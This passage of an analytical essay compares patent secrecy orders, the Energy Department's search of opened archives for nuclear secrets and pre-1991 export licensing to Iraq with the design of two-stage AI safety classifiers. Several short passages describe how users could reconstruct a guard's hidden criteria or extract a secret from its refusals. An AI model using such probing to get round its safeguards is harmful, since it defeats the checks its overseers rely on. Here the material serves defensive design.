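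Dividing the two stages this way is sensible because a mistaken referral takes up some of a reviewer's time and delays the application, whereas a mistaken order can put an inventor out of business. It is hard to tell how much protection the stricter wording gives in practice, since the agencies judge for themselves whether they have met it.

The agencies' experts sometimes decline to order secrecy. Nestor describes an inventor named Farag who applied for a patent on a cheap, fast process for separating uranium-235, which he said could serve peaceful uses or make nuclear bombs. Farag himself asked for a secrecy order. The Departments of Defense and Energy refused, so he sued, and in 2007 a federal court held that the danger from someone reading his application was "too remote and generalized" to give him a case. Perhaps the agencies doubted that the process worked. Whatever the reason, the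 experts saw an application about separating bomb material and left it public. A screener with only a list of subjects could hardly have made that decision.

The Patent Office issues three types of order:

- Type 1 covers unclassified technology that is subject to export controls. The owner can still disclose it for legitimate business purposes, such as making and selling it in the United States, and can apply for patents in certain allied countries.
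- Type 2 covers material that is classified or could be, when the owner has a security agreement with the Department of Defense. The owner must handle it like any other classified material.
- Type 3 covers everything else, including material sensitive enough to classify whose owner has no such agreement. The owner can't tell anyone about it without written consent from the Commissioner, although the office often attaches a permit that relaxes this.

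A private inventor with no military ties can face the tightest restrictions, because they have no approved channel for sharing the secret.

The 1991 account also reports that Type 2 orders gave an application's classification level but did not mark which parts were secret, so the holder had to treat all of it as secret. Some of the patent attorneys had no clearance or no secure place to keep it. An AI guard that blocks a long answer without identifying the dangerous passage would likewise needlessly withhold the harmless parts.

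An inventor who receives an order also learns that the military cares about the idea. The Patent Office tries to limit what people can infer from this. Its manual states that an order doesn't indicate an invention's value or any government plan to use it. An inventor who has already told a US citizen in the United States about the invention must warn that person about the order, but if the inventor has told a foreign national, the inventor must report the disclosure to the office and say nothing to that person. The manual doesn't explain the difference, but a warning would show the foreign national which of the inventor's ideas the military cares about.

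### How many inventions become secret

When the government's 2024 fiscal year ended in September, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect. The Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. The Navy sponsored 168 of them and the Air Force 113. Type 2 orders on classified material of domestic origin rose from 8 to 94. The figures come with no explanation, so we can't tell whether the military found more dangerous inventions, filed more applications of its own, or changed how it handled the paperwork.

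New orders seem to have dropped again in fiscal 2025. In *Your patent sucks*, a video for inventors, the patent attorney Hansen (2026) gives a total of 6,543 orders in effect. An unsigned web article, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), evidently updated since its stated date, reports 102 new orders and 30 withdrawn ones. The article is a weak source, but the difference between its two numbers exactly matches the change in the total.

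The Patent Office received about 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, 2 percent more than the year before, according to *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* by the office's director, Squires (2026). That works out to one new secrecy order for every 1,300 applications in 2024 and one for every 4,700 in 2025.

These ratios are only a rough guide to the base rate of dangerous inventions. Most orders apply to inventions developed with government support (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). The Patent Office doesn't check the technical content of government-owned applications. The agencies review their own and tell the office which to keep secret. An applicant whose invention is already classified must also obtain a secrecy order. Many orders therefore concern inventions that the government knew to be sensitive before anyone at the Patent Office saw them.

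The orders on private inventors are a better guide to the screeners' work. The office calls these "John Doe" orders and counted 25 in fiscal 2023 and none in 2024. Hansen gives 18 for 2025. The average over the six years from 2020 is about 16 a year, or roughly one for every 30,000 applications at the current rate of filing. But these figures count only the inventions that agencies chose to make secret, so they leave out dangerous inventions that the screeners missed and include harmless ones that an agency was too cautious about.

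The yearly figures omit the number of applications the Patent Office refers to the agencies. In a 1997 law review article, Sabing Lee reported that about 3 percent of applications covered subjects on the list and that the military sought secrecy for 5 to 10 percent of those it reviewed. At today's volume, these rates would produce about 14,000 referrals and between 700 and 1,400 orders a year. The actual number of orders is far lower, even with the government's own inventions included, so at least one of the two rates must have fallen, but the public can't find out which.

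The total keeps rising because agencies add orders much faster than they remove them. From fiscal 2020 to 2024 the Patent Office imposed 674 orders and rescinded 81. The Department of Defense requires its agencies to reconsider each order every year, but an agency gains little by releasing an invention and could be blamed if the release went badly.

### A list that inventors can't read

The most recent readable version of the review list dates from January 1971, and the Federation of American Scientists obtained it through a freedom of information request. The list includes chemical warfare agents and noise devices for psychological warfare, but also solar photovoltaic generators and inflatable boats. One entry covers any weapons system with components that "would bring about a unique result or results", which could describe almost any new weapon.

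Broad entries like these make sense if the list only decides which inventions an expert reviews, but they would be terrible grounds for suppressing one. The maker of an inflatable raft can tolerate a short review if the reviewer knows enough about rafts to clear the invention.

Later versions are almost entirely redacted. Nestor examined the 2009 version, in which the censors left the main headings, such as "Vehicles" and "Power Supply", and covered the entries beneath them. The headings are the same as in 1971. The entries may have changed a great deal in those 38 years, and the Pentagon's rules call for periodic updates, but outsiders can't check whether the list kept up with the technology.

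Inventors get no other useful warning. The standard application form has a box for applications connected to an existing secrecy order, and it cites a regulation that doesn't explain what might count as a threat. Someone working alone could spend years and their savings on an invention before learning that they can't sell it or talk about it. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) also complained that, without the current criteria, nobody outside the government knows how much the system covers.

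The main argument for keeping the list secret is the mosaic theory, the idea that an adversary can combine harmless-looking pieces of information into something damaging. The argument has some force here because foreign governments could learn from a detailed, current list which technologies the US military considers important, much as the wartime request to editors not to mention uranium showed that uranium mattered. New entries would reveal the most, since they would show what the military had recently begun to worry about.

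Nestor accepts that the government must hide some entries but doubts that it must hide nearly all of them. Her best evidence is that the United Kingdom released its own list in 2008 with few redactions, leaving visible entries as specific as protecting microwave receivers against very strong signals. The two countries cooperate on secret patents, so she presumes that their lists are similar. If they are, the American redactions protect little that a foreign government couldn't read in the British version. But the lists could differ in the entries that matter most, and we can't rule this out without seeing the American one. In any case, she proposes only that the government publish a version with phrases like "land or amphibious combat vehicle components", which would tell a foreign army little it didn't already know.

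### The legal case against secrecy orders

Nestor also argues that inventions can now more easily become public before the office screens them. A law that took effect in 2013 gave inventors more freedom to reveal an invention before applying for a patent. They can now publish it or put it on sale anywhere in the world and still apply within a year. A secrecy order is nearly pointless once the invention is public. The director of the National Security Agency made this point in 1979 about an inventor whose application had run into trouble, saying that if the inventor had published in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order".

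She doesn't count how often early disclosure defeats the screening. It may be rare, because many other countries have stricter rules about disclosure, so an inventor who wants patents abroad has a good reason to keep quiet until filing. Congress could close the gap by withdrawing the one-year allowance for sensitive inventions, but that would be fair only if inventors could find out which inventions are sensitive.

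Nestor's constitutional objection is that a secrecy order is a prior restraint, meaning the government forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. American courts are very reluctant to allow this. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, even though the government had written the documents itself, whereas a private inventor's idea never belonged to the government. She thinks some orders would survive this objection because the danger is serious enough, so the Act as a whole may be constitutional even if a particular order isn't.

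Nestor found only two relevant court cases in which an inventor raised the free speech argument. In one of them, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. The Air Force lifted the secrecy order before the court considered their free speech claim, and the court ruled that they no longer had an injury it could remedy. If they had sued earlier, they would have had to argue about an invention they weren't allowed to describe. They received a $63,000 settlement in December 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* page.

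For an AI guard, the weak appeals process matters more than the constitutional question, because a company that refuses to answer isn't censoring anyone in the legal sense. The agency that imposes a secrecy order also decides whether to lift it, and it bears little of the harm if it is wrong. A team that runs a guard is in a similar position if its managers judge it only by the dangerous answers it lets through.

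### What wartime secrecy did to inventors

The best evidence on the effects of secrecy orders comes from the Second World War, when the Patent Office issued them for more than 11,000 applications, or roughly one in 25. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies this program. Gross found surviving records for 8,475 of the applications and left out Manhattan Project patents because the government kept them secret long after the war.

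The wartime screening also had two stages, but the people at the first stage knew more. The Patent Office had 65 examining divisions, each specializing in a subject, and the head examiner of each forwarded applications that seemed related to national defense. Technical staff from four agencies then reviewed them. The agencies sought secrecy for about 25 percent of the applications they evaluated in 1941 and 40 percent in 1945, compared with the 5 to 10 percent that Lee reported for the 1990s. The wartime rates may have been higher because subject experts made better referrals than a list does, but the agencies also had more reason to seek secrecy during a war.

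Any one of the four agencies could impose a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift it, which took two to six months. An official at the time described a natural tendency to "play it safe" and leave orders in place. A rule like this catches more dangerous inventions because a single reviewer can impose an order, but it also lets the most nervous reviewer set the standard for everyone.

Gross couldn't simply compare secret patents with public ones, because the reviewers had chosen the more important inventions. Patents that had been under secrecy orders ended up with more than one and a half times as many citations from later patents as typical patents of the same type and year. He relied instead on how the program ended. The government lifted nearly all the orders on November 30, 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have spent five years in secret and one from 1945 only a few months.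 If secrecy holds back later work, the inventions with the longest secrecy should have suffered most. In simplified form, he estimated

(S₁₉₄₅ − N₁₉₄₅) − (S₁₉₄₀ − N₁₉₄₀)

where S is the share of secret patents that later patents cited, N is the share for other patents of the same technical class, and the subscript is the year of filing. A positive result means that shorter secrecy left an invention more likely to inspire others.

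Gross found no clear effect across all patents. But among owners without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited than those from 1940. Contractors' patents showed no such difference, plausibly because contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, so their ideas still reached the people most likely to use them. Gross also found no effect on how often owners cited their own secret patents, which is expected because they always knew about the inventions.

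The damage to later invention was mostly temporary. The difference showed up in patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded, so other inventors seem to have lost a few years of follow-on work.

The effect on the owners lasted longer. Firms that received many secrecy orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting in it, through at least 1960. Small firms and those without government research contracts accounted for most of the change. Firms may have moved their research elsewhere or kept their inventions as trade secrets, and the two are hard to tell apart in patent data. Gross leans toward the first explanation because large firms, which would find it easier to rely on trade secrets, reacted less.

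He also took 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war and searched for them in the product catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

To test whether the orders kept technology out of view, Gross tracked how often 1,143 new terms from wartime patent titles appeared in other patents and in books scanned by Google. Until 1945, terms from secret patents were no more common than the rest, but their use then jumped and stayed higher. Terms from applications that the agencies had reviewed but left public showed no such jump in the books, which suggests that the orders made the difference.

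This is good evidence that the public didn't read about the inventions. It's weaker evidence that the orders were responsible, because other wartime security rules covered many of the same technologies. It also can't show whether enemy governments learned of the inventions, because secrets passed by spies don't show up in libraries, as when Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the details of the plutonium bomb.

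### Two stages in an AI guard

The guard in *Constitutional Classifiers++* divides its work much as the Patent Office does, with a first check that takes little computing and a stronger second classifier. It used about one-fortieth as much computing as an earlier version that ran one strong classifier on every exchange, and it refused 0.05 percent of requests in real use.

Some simple arithmetic explains why two stages help and where they can fail. Let r₁ be the recall of the first stage and f₁ its false positive rate. Let r₂ and f₂ be the same figures for the second stage, measured only on the items that reach it. Then

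overall recall = r₁ × r₂

overall false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

average cost per item = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of checking one item at each stage and e is the share of items that the first stage escalates.

Suppose the first stage flags 3 percent of harmless items and the second stage wrongly blocks 2 percent of those. Only 0.06 percent of harmless items are then blocked. But if each stage catches 95 percent of the dangerous items it sees, the two together catch about 90 percent. The second stage sees only what the first stage flags, so it can correct the first stage's false alarms but not its misses. The first stage should therefore err toward flagging, as the "might be" test allows.

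The cost formula also limits how many exchanges the first check can escalate. If the first check used no compute and the second used as much as the classifier it replaced, a fortyfold saving would mean escalating one exchange in 40, or 2.5 percent. A second stage that used less compute would allow more escalations. If the Patent Office referred about 3 percent of applications in the 1990s, its rate was similar, and its second stage is much more expensive because military experts have to read technical documents.

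The two systems differ most in how well anyone can measure r₁. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes more than 1,700 hours of paid attacks on the guard, which let its developers count what got through. The Patent Office could run a similar test by slipping dummy applications into the queue. Outsiders can't judge the office's recall because they have neither the list nor the applications that the screeners passed.

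An AI guard's criteria are also harder to keep secret. Filing a patent application takes time and money, and the office learns who the applicant is. A chatbot user can ask a thousand slightly different questions in an afternoon and note which ones are refused, so a determined attacker can reconstruct much of the list. Ordinary users won't go to that trouble, and the refusals will just confuse them. An AI developer therefore gives away less than the Patent Office would by publishing the broad subjects its guard checks, provided it keeps secret the detailed examples used to train the second stage.

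The Patent Office's screeners only have to recognize that an application concerns a sensitive subject, which also offers some reassurance about pairing a guard with a hazard-filtered generator. The low-compute check in *Constitutional Classifiers++* depends on the generator's internal activity, and it might still work on a generator that knows nothing about dangerous virology if it only has to recognize the subject. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models could do roughly that, since they learned to refuse questions from the missing field while remaining poor at telling its branches apart. A check on such a model might therefore be good enough to select what the knowledgeable guard should read, although their experiments didn't test this.

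## The search for nuclear weapons secrets in opened archives

In the late 1990s the US government had to look for nuclear secrets in files it had already opened to the public, whereas the Patent Office's screeners check documents before the public sees them. The Energy Department, which decides what counts as Restricted Data, had reviewers go through more than 200 million pages at the National Archives and reported their findings to Congress. Its counts are an unusually good public record of how rare real secrets are among ordinary papers, and its training courses indicate how much a person has to learn to recognize one.

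### How the secrets got out

In 1995 President Clinton signed Executive Order 12958, under which most secret records of historical value would become public automatically after 25 years. Agencies had until April 2000 to go through the backlog and pick out the exceptions. They declassified about 13 million pages a year from 1980 to 1994 and almost 200 million a year from 1996 to 1998.

The order did not cover nuclear weapons secrets, because a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, protects them. Only the Energy Department can declassify Restricted Data. It shares authority with the Defense Department over a second category, Formerly Restricted Data, which covers the military use of the weapons, such as their numbers, storage locations and explosive power. Despite its name, Formerly Restricted Data is still secret.

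Both kinds of secret had spread into the files of the State Department and the armed forces, whose reviewers often couldn't recognize them. But in three of the five groups of leaked files that the Department of Energy (1999) described in its first report to Congress, the secret records were correctly marked, so a reviewer didn't need to know about weapons to catch them. Either nobody had looked at those pages, or the person who looked didn't know what the markings meant.

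In later batches the markings were usually wrong or missing, as they were on 225 of the 288 leaked documents in one 2001 report and 470 of the 489 in a 2003 report. A reviewer who relied on the markings would have cleared nearly all of the 2003 documents. The Energy Department found no leaked documents of its own in either batch. This fits the idea that the releases came from people who didn't know the subject, but the department was judging its own record.

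### The law of 1998

The Senate's first response was to require a page-by-page review of every secret record more than 25 years old. The National Archives (1998) "vehemently" opposed this in a letter from its head, John Carlin. The Archives had over 495 million pages to check, and Carlin saw no sense in searching Second World War records of combat boot purchases for bomb designs. He proposed a survey to find the sets of files that might contain nuclear weapons secrets, followed by a page-by-page review of only those sets.

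Congress followed much of this advice. *Protection Against Inadvertent Release of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1998), a section of that year's defense law, required page-by-page review except for records "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear secrets. It also suspended the release of whole sets of unread files until the Energy Department and the Archives had a plan. In 1999 Congress extended the requirement to records that agencies had already declassified, and the Energy Department began searching the open shelves.

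The *Special Historical Records Review Plan (Supplement)* (2000) explains how agencies sort their files by series, which are sets of records that an office kept together. A series that is highly unlikely to contain nuclear secrets goes through ordinary declassification. If a series is likely to contain them, a specially trained reviewer reads every page. If the agency can't tell, a reviewer with less training reads every page, and the whole series goes to the specially trained reviewer if even one nuclear secret is found.

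Sorting the records takes some historical knowledge. Even the Department of Agriculture tested plants and animal products for radioactive residue during weapons tests, and the FBI's files cover the investigation of Klaus Fuchs. The plan therefore gives more weight to judgments based on sampling the records than to those based on box titles.

### What the reviewers found

The table draws on the Department of Energy's *Third Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2001) and on the fourth (2001), seventh (2002), eighth, ninth (2002), twelfth, twenty-first and twenty-fifth (2007) reports in that series. A secret page here is one that contains Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data.

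| Report | Pages examined | Documents with secrets | Secret pages | Secret pages per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, May 2001 | 100 million | 288 | 840 | 8 |
| Fourth, August 2001 | 28 million | 20 | 60 | 2 |
| Seventh, May 2002 | 2 million | 47 | 94 | 47 |
| Eighth, August 2002 | 1.5 million | 166 | 422 | 281 |
| Ninth, November 2002 | 1.5 million | 189 | 336 | 224 |
| Twelfth, August 2003 | 1.28 million | 489 | 574 | 448 |
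| Twenty-first, May 2006 | 2.59 million | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Twenty-fifth, May 2007 | 4.03 million | 515 | 1,193 | 296 |

The highest rate came from a batch not included in the table. Aftergood (2006), in *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*, gives 736 secret pages out of about 465,000 for the twenty-second report, or roughly 1,600 per million. That is more than 700 times the rate in the fourth report.

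Of the 840 secret pages in the third report, 760 contained only military secrets, such as yields and storage locations. The other 80 contained bomb design information, including the number of detonators and the dimensions of nuclear material in weapons of the 1940s and 1950s. The Energy Department argued that old designs are the most useful to a country building its first bomb because they are simpler.

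### Why the rates differ so much

The later batches were almost certainly richer in secrets because the reviewers had chosen them for that reason, although the Department of Energy didn't explain how it picked each one. In its third and fourth reports, from May and August 2001, the department said its immediate aim was to find the open file series "most at risk" of containing secrets and hold them back for detailed analysis. By May 2002 it was reporting that all records that might contain secrets were off the public shelves. After that the batches shrank from tens of millions of pages to one or two million and the rates rose steeply, as we'd expect if the reviewers had moved from surveying the shelves to reading the records they had pulled.

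The reviewers probably also read the later batches more carefully. The department had 44 people on this work in late 1999. If the team was still that size in the summer of 2001 and worked full time, it had about three seconds for each of the 28 million pages in the fourth report. On the same assumption, it had nearly forty seconds for each page in the twelfth report, even though it also had to check another 813,000 newly declassified pages that quarter. The team may have been larger, but it would have had to be many times larger to read 28 million pages properly in three months. In the early reports, "examined" probably meant sampled or skimmed. If so, the low rates partly reflect secrets the reviewers missed.

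The secrets were also clustered. One Army file series supplied 338 of the 489 documents in the twelfth report, so a single series could more than double a batch's rate. The 2006 microfilm batch was an exception to the upward trend, since it came late in the search but had only nine secret pages in 2.59 million.

The base rate of nuclear secrets in government files depends on which files are searched, so eight per million and 448 per million can both be right for the pages they cover. A developer measuring how often users ask an AI model something dangerous would have the same difficulty, since the rate among all chats is a poor guide to the rate among chats on enriching uranium.

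### What the search cost

By August 2006 the department had reviewed 204 million pages and found 2,766 documents containing secrets, according to figures that the historian William Burr obtained and Aftergood reported. The review had cost nearly $22 million, which is about ten cents for each page reviewed, almost $8,000 for each document found and around $3,300 for each secret page. The full cost was probably higher, since the 2000 plan estimated that the new rules would cost the Energy and Defense Departments and the Archives a combined total of about $10 million a year, including training.

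The benefit of this spending is hard to judge. The Department of Energy found compelling evidence in only one of its first cases that a researcher had obtained and used a leaked secret, and that secret concerned weapons stationed in a foreign country in the early 1950s. Carlin knew of no evidence that declassification had affected the spread of nuclear weapons. Neither point is very reassuring, because a foreign weapons designer who found something useful in the reading room would have no reason to disclose it. Three of the documents in the third report later turned up on the internet.

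Burr accepted the case for retrieving weapon designs, but objected that the guidelines also made reviewers impound documents with "little or no sensitivity". He wanted better guidelines. In *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?* (2006), he showed that the government had begun to withhold Cold War missile numbers after decades of efforts to make them public. A reviewer who pulls such a page has followed the rules, so the department counts it as a success, though a historian would call it a false positive. An AI guard can go wrong in the same way if its developer defines the danger too broadly, and testing the guard against that definition won't reveal the mistake.

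Withdrawing whole reels of microfilm created more false positives. The Department of Energy reported that when reviewers found the nine secret pages on microfilm, the Archives withdrew seven reels and a glass slide. Each reel held the equivalent of 2,100 pages, so the public lost access to almost 15,000 pages.

### Training outsiders to recognize a secret

The Energy Department couldn't read every agency's files forever, so it taught other agencies' reviewers to recognize nuclear secrets. By late 2002 it had trained about 2,000 people.

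Anyone reviewing old records under the plan had to attend at least a half-day seminar, which required no clearance. The specialists who read the file series likely to contain nuclear weapons secrets took a five-day course and had to pass an exam. They needed either a Q clearance, which the Energy Department grants for access to Restricted Data, or a military clearance with special approval for nuclear weapon design information.

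The course began with the history of the nuclear program and basic nuclear science, then covered how weapons work and how the military used them. Students practiced on weapons documents before studying reactors, uranium separation and naval propulsion. They also reviewed the main areas the government had already declassified, which a reviewer needs to know to avoid withholding public facts. A draft timetable gave weapon design and manufacture about six hours.

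The course still runs, in a shorter form. The Department of Energy's *Course Catalog* (2026) lists it at three or four days, with 14 modules and the same clearance requirement. Two modules cover weapon design, and only the advanced one is labeled "classified". The department scheduled six sessions between April and October 2026, one of them at the National Security Agency.

Graduates can't declassify any nuclear secrets they find, but they can set a suspicious document aside and refer it to the Energy Department. A reviewer who is unsure can therefore pass the question to someone who knows more.

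The department also trains people who put classification markings on new documents, but teaches them almost nothing about weapons. *The RD Classifiers Course* (2012), a slide briefing for other agencies, covers the legal categories, the markings and who may make which decisions. It states at the start that it "does not cover technical information". The 2026 version takes 90 minutes online and requires no clearance.

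Such a short briefing can work because the students are allowed to classify documents only in areas where they already have expertise, and they should have access to written guidance on what is secret. A reviewer at the Archives may open a box on any subject from any decade, often with no reliable markings, so the longer course has to teach some of the physics.

The department credited the training with a large drop in errors. When it checked 813,000 newly declassified pages in 2003, it found 45 documents that agencies had wrongly declassified, compared with 489 in the 1.28 million older pages of the same report. The new pages had about a seventh of the older pages' error rate per page. But without the one bad Army series, the older pages' rate would have been only about twice that of the new ones. The new pages also had nearly twenty times the error rate of the 100 million pages in the third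 report, most of which agencies had declassified before the training began. The training probably helped, but the batches were chosen in such different ways that comparing them can't show how much.

### Recognizing a secret without knowing how to build anything

*Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, an Energy Department booklet for government and industry staff, is the best evidence that people can learn to recognize some possible nuclear secrets without knowing how to design weapons. It lists subjects likely to involve nuclear secrets, such as isotope separation and military reactors, and phrases that might indicate them. The department still offers a version on a web page dated May 2026. Unlike the Patent Office's review list, this one is open to anyone. It can be public because a list of subjects doesn't teach anyone how to separate isotopes.

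The unclassified part of the third report to Congress goes further and lists the kinds of secrets found, including "number of detonators" and "tamper materials", the materials that surround a bomb's core. It doesn't give the number or name the materials, so a reader learns which questions have secret answers without learning the answers. That's enough for much of the work. A reviewer can set aside a sentence that gives the number of detonators in a weapon without knowing whether the number is right.

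This method works poorly on unlabelled or partly declassified information. A reviewer who has only a list of topics can't interpret a table of dimensions with no heading. One fact about a weapon may also be public and another secret, and a reviewer who can't tell which is which has to flag both. The specialists' course seems designed for these cases, and they are probably why it includes a classified module. The clearance by itself proves less, since reviewers would need one anyway to read secret files.

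Even the specialists don't learn to build a bomb, because six hours of lectures can explain what the parts of a weapon do but can't replace the calculations, materials and workshop skill needed to make one work. Recognizing a weapons secret therefore seems to require some sensitive facts, but much less than a designer's knowledge.

An AI guard for nuclear topics could be built in the same way, with most of its training at the level of questions and only a little at the level of answers. Leaving out the answers also keeps users from learning them through the guard's refusals. If a guard held the true number of detonators and blocked only that number, a user could ask the generator to repeat one number after another and learn the secret from the refusal. A guard that blocks every number does not reveal which one is true. The Energy Department applies similar reasoning to people. Its rule on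 *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) warns that merely commenting on published information that may be secret can damage national security.

The comparison is weaker for biology. Nuclear secrets have a legal definition and decades of written guidance on which facts are secret. No such guide covers virology, where the same published method may help make a vaccine or a weapon. A developer would first have to write a guide, with help from people who know the dangerous material well.

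### What a check does with very rare secrets

Suppose an automatic guard had read the 100 million pages in the third report, and suppose the 840 secret pages were all there were. With a recall of 95 percent, it would catch 798 of them. With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, it would also flag about 100,000 harmless pages:

798 ÷ (798 + 99,999) ≈ 0.8 percent

Fewer than one flag in 100 would be right, even though the guard makes the correct decision on 99.9 percent of pages. If the reviewers had missed half the secrets and the true number was 1,680, the share of flags that were right would still be under 2 percent.

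A second check makes the result usable. Send the 100,797 flagged pages to an expert who also catches 95 percent of the secrets and wrongly keeps 1 percent of the harmless pages:

secret pages kept: 798 × 0.95 ≈ 758

harmless pages kept: 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Now about 43 percent of the withheld pages are truly secret. At a minute a page, the expert could finish reading them all in less than a year, whereas reading all 100 million pages would take about 800 working years. As with any two-stage check, more secret pages get through, in this case 82 of the 840 instead of 42.

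The 1 percent is optimistic, because the harmless pages that reach the expert already looked like secrets to the guard. If the expert wrongly keeps 20 percent of them, about 20,000 harmless pages stay withheld and the share of correct decisions drops below 4 percent. A second check may do little better than this unless it uses information the first check lacks, such as which facts the government has already released.

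Carlin's survey raises the proportion of secret pages before anyone reads a page. The same guard, run on the 1.28 million pages in the twelfth report, would catch about 545 of the 574 secret pages and flag about 1,280 harmless ones. About 30 percent of its flags would be right, compared with 0.8 percent before. Adding the optimistic expert would raise the figure to nearly 98 percent.

The survey misses the secrets in the files it skips. If those files resemble the 28 million pages in the fourth report, every 100 million skipped pages contain about 200 secret ones, or more if the reviewers of those 28 million pages were skimming. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the secret pages contain, because releasing 200 old storage locations would probably do little harm, while releasing one complete weapon design might do a great deal.

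An AI developer could similarly sort conversations by subject and closely check only those on risky subjects. Under the plan, one discovered secret makes the whole file series suspect. The developer could apply the same rule to accounts, examining the rest of an account's conversations after one confirmed dangerous request. It should wait for confirmation because, if a first check as inaccurate as the one above could trigger the rule, more than 99 of every 100 suspected accounts would belong to harmless users.

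The expert's year of reading is harder to reproduce in an AI guard system. The Archives could keep a doubtful box closed for months, but a chatbot's user expects an answer in seconds. Another model therefore usually has to do the second check on a live conversation, and human experts can review only a sample afterward.

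## Export licensing offices and the sales to Iraq before 1991

A company that waits months for an export license may lose its customer, so licensing offices have to look for danger quickly. They also weigh that danger against the value of the trade. Between 1985 and 1990, the US government approved the sale to Iraq of $1.5 billion in goods with both civilian and military uses. Some of the approved buyers turned out to be working on nuclear weapons. The officials who approved the sales lacked important facts about Iraq, but they were also carrying out a policy that favored trade with it.

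### Who decides

The government publishes a list of controlled goods with technical limits, such as how precisely a machine tool can cut, and the exporter makes the first judgment about whether its product exceeds them. An exporter that isn't sure can ask the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the licensing system.

BIS checks the names on each application against its internal watch lists and refers the application to the Defense, Energy and State Departments. According to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, each department then separately recommends approving the application, denying it or returning it without action. A department can also decide that it doesn't need to see certain kinds of application. Disagreements go to an interagency committee and can go as high as the President. BIS then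 records the decision.

Most of the nuclear weapons expertise is in the Energy Department, whose laboratories design American weapons. The Defense Department considers the military consequences of a sale, and the State Department considers foreign policy. The Commerce Department, whose wider job is to promote American business, issues the license.

The system of the 1980s was similar, with special rules for goods that could help make nuclear weapons. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994), Commerce had a Nuclear Referral List of these goods, much like the Patent Office's review list, and Energy kept a watch list of suspicious buyers. Commerce was supposed to send Energy every application for a listed item. But to reduce its workload, Energy had agreed in writing to let Commerce alone decide applications for more than half of the listed items, unless the buyer, the use or the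 country raised concern.

According to GAO, the Commerce Department handled 34,281 applications from fiscal 1988 to 1992 for nuclear-related exports to 36 countries that the government considered a potential proliferation concern. It decided about half of them without consulting the Energy Department.

| Level that settled the application | Applications | Approved | Denied | Returned, pending or withdrawn |
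|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | 15,828 | 14,205 | 101 | 1,515 |
| Interagency nuclear export subgroup | 1,140 | 695 | 112 | 333 |
| Assistant secretaries' committee | 104 | 30 | 6 | 68 |
| Export Administration Review Board | 19 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| President | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Fewer than 4 percent of all the applications went beyond Energy. The subgroup denied a larger share than Energy did because its cases were more sensitive, and because Energy generally had to send it any application that Energy wanted denied. The approval rate jumped again at the review board, where all 19 cases were computers for Israel and the argument was probably more about diplomacy than the technology.

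The agencies had different attitudes to risk. Of the cases that reached the assistant secretaries between March 1991 and July 1992, Defense had voted at the subgroup to deny 63 percent, Energy 47 percent, Commerce 13 percent and State 8 percent. Defense officials complained that Energy looked mainly at how sophisticated an item was and whether it suited its stated purpose, and too little at politics in the buyer's country. They also thought Energy underrated what a less developed country could do with simple equipment. Iraq's program lends some support to this second complaint, since one of its secret methods of enriching uranium used large electromagnets, as a plant at Oak Ridge had done in the Second World War.

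Some applications that should have gone to Energy never did. From October 1987 to May 1992, Commerce approved about 130 licenses for listed goods without the required review. Commerce officials blamed an inexperienced licensing officer for many of them. Commerce also approved nearly 1,500 licenses for unlisted goods going to buyers on Energy's watch list. About 500 of these were for buyers marked as sensitive, meaning that Energy linked the buyers to work on nuclear weapons or weapons material. Commerce said its officers had come to treat the watch list as a general guide because Energy had repeatedly said that it didn't want to see certain cases.

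### What the United States approved for Iraq

The Commerce Department approved 771 export licenses for Iraq between 1985 and 1990, according to GAO's *Iraq* (1994). It rejected 39 applications and returned another 323, mostly because they were incomplete. So it approved about 68 percent of the applications and rejected about 3 percent.

Iraq received much less than the $1.5 billion total, because three licenses for heavy trucks accounted for over $1 billion of it and the buyers backed out before any trucks shipped. Commerce also approved $308 million in aircraft, helicopters and parts. Most of the licenses were for computers and other electronics, which were worth much less but could matter more to a weapons designer.

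The New York Times reported in 1991 that the Commerce Department's inspector general was investigating its records, after a policy group found discrepancies between the department's internal documents and the list of licenses it had given Congress.

According to GAO's nuclear report, Commerce received 410 applications for nuclear-related exports to Iraq between October 1987 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on August 2, 1990. It approved 253 and denied 20. It's unclear how many of these applications were seen by Energy's weapons experts. The 130 licenses for listed goods that should have gone to Energy but didn't included a few computers for Iraq and Iran, and 26 of the 1,500 for unlisted goods were for Iraq, Iran or Pakistan. *Licensing Mass Destruction*, a 1991 analysis by the Wisconsin Project, a research group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, argued that Commerce had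 approved some sales to Iraq without the consultation that federal rules required. The group called this a "massive breakdown" of export controls.

In fiscal 1988 and 1989 the US government approved 23 licenses for computer equipment to buyers that the United Nations later identified as part of Iraq's nuclear weapons program. Three covered personal computers for the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, the program's headquarters, and six covered small computers for state enterprises that were enriching uranium. A US government assessment concluded that Iraq may have used such computers to design weapons and to run machine tools that made parts for them.

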